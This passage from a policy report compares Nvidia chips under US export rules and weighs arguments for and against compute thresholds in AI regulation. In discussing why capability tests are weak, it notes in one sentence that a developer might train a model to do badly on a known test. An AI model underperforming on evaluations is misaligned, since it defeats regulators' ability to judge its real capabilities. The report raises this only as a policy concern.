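Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300 with the best chips that Nvidia could export under different versions of the policy. Under the early 2025 rules, the best exportable chip was the H20, and the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 if the government received 25 percent of the sales. This reduced the gap to 3.54 times, the same as it would have been under the original 2022 rules.

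The gap in cost is much smaller and also depends on the number format. The next table includes estimates for 16-bit arithmetic, based on the B300's 16-bit speed.

| Gap between the B300 and | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 23.6× | 3.54× |
| 16-bit speed | 17× | 2.5× |
| Total processing performance per dollar | 5.16× | 2.57× |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 3.7× | 1.8× |

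The 5.16-fold gap per dollar is almost exactly what Scharre's formula gives for 2025. The agreement is partly coincidental, because the B300's score is based on its 4-bit speed, and few developers were training in 4 bits. For 16-bit training, the H20's penalty was 3.7-fold. Allowing exports of the H200 halved the penalty in both formats.

The gap soon widened again. Rubin, which went into full production in 2026, has a TPP of about 140,000, almost nine times the H200's, and is four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Approving a better chip once therefore narrows the gap only until the next generation arrives. To keep the gap constant, the government would have to raise the limit as fast as the best chips improve.

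The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries could import up to 50,000 advanced GPUs a year, or more if they met security requirements, and rivals such as China could buy practically none (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The framework also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, before most of its requirements took effect. The older performance limits on sales to China remained.

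Scharre and Del Sozzo et al. both pointed out a gap in the export controls that let developers in restricted countries rent chips in data centres elsewhere. The United States had restricted this kind of access by late November 2026.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last. Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading to America and continental Europe during the industrial revolution, and restrictions give China a strong reason to develop its own chips. Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is only slightly behind the H200. But Huawei's production capacity was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, and the estimate they cite puts it at about 2 percent in 2027. For the next few years, the number of chips China can obtain probably matters more than the quality of its best chip.

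### The dispute over keeping compute thresholds

All these rules assume that more computing power in training produces more capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its results improve when it reasons for longer, so its abilities depend on the computing power used to run it as well as to train it. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which did better than many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini would almost certainly have been below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects.

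They also argue that training compute is becoming harder to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts. A model that keeps learning while customers use it might never finish training. If a large model helps discover a better design, regulators have to decide whether a small model with that design should count as large. States may answer these questions differently, and a developer just below a threshold has reason to prefer the most favourable answer.

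Improvements after the main training run cause a similar problem. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites evidence that techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with well over 10^26. The article suggests setting the threshold below the level that worries regulators, as a safety margin. This would cover more of these models, but also more harmless ones.

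Defenders reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models worth testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that regulators without some filter would have to require expensive safety tests for every new model, which large companies could afford much more easily than start-ups. Other filters also have weaknesses. For instance, regulators can count a model's users only after its release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Direct tests of a model's abilities also come late, and a developer might train a model to do badly on a known test.

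Transformer suggests covering reasoning models by counting the compute used in reinforcement learning or in running the model, or by adding a clause for any model as capable as those above the threshold. The EU's power to designate smaller models works like such a clause, so the objection about small models is weaker against the EU's law than against the American ones. New York's original provision on distilled models would have helped too, but legislators removed it.

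Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law would cover OpenAI's small models as well as its large ones. It would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of company secrets. But it would miss a powerful model from a company with a small budget. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, although that doesn't establish how much it spent in total.

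They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates because companies change more slowly than models. But higher spending has driven most of the growth in frontier training compute, and if spending kept rising, more companies would exceed $1 billion even if chip prices stayed the same.

Caputo's objection applies to export controls as well as to training thresholds. He argued in early 2025 that developers were running short of good training data and would turn to other methods. He thought this could let more companies compete and make large training runs a poor guide to who is building dangerous systems. The largest training runs have grown more slowly since Grok-3, which fits his prediction. But developers continue to build larger models, so training compute still helps to identify the leaders.

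The shift to reasoning matters for export controls because TPP measures only arithmetic. Running a model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more memory than an H100 despite its low TPP. A TPP limit designed to slow training therefore does less to stop a developer from running a reasoning model for a long time.
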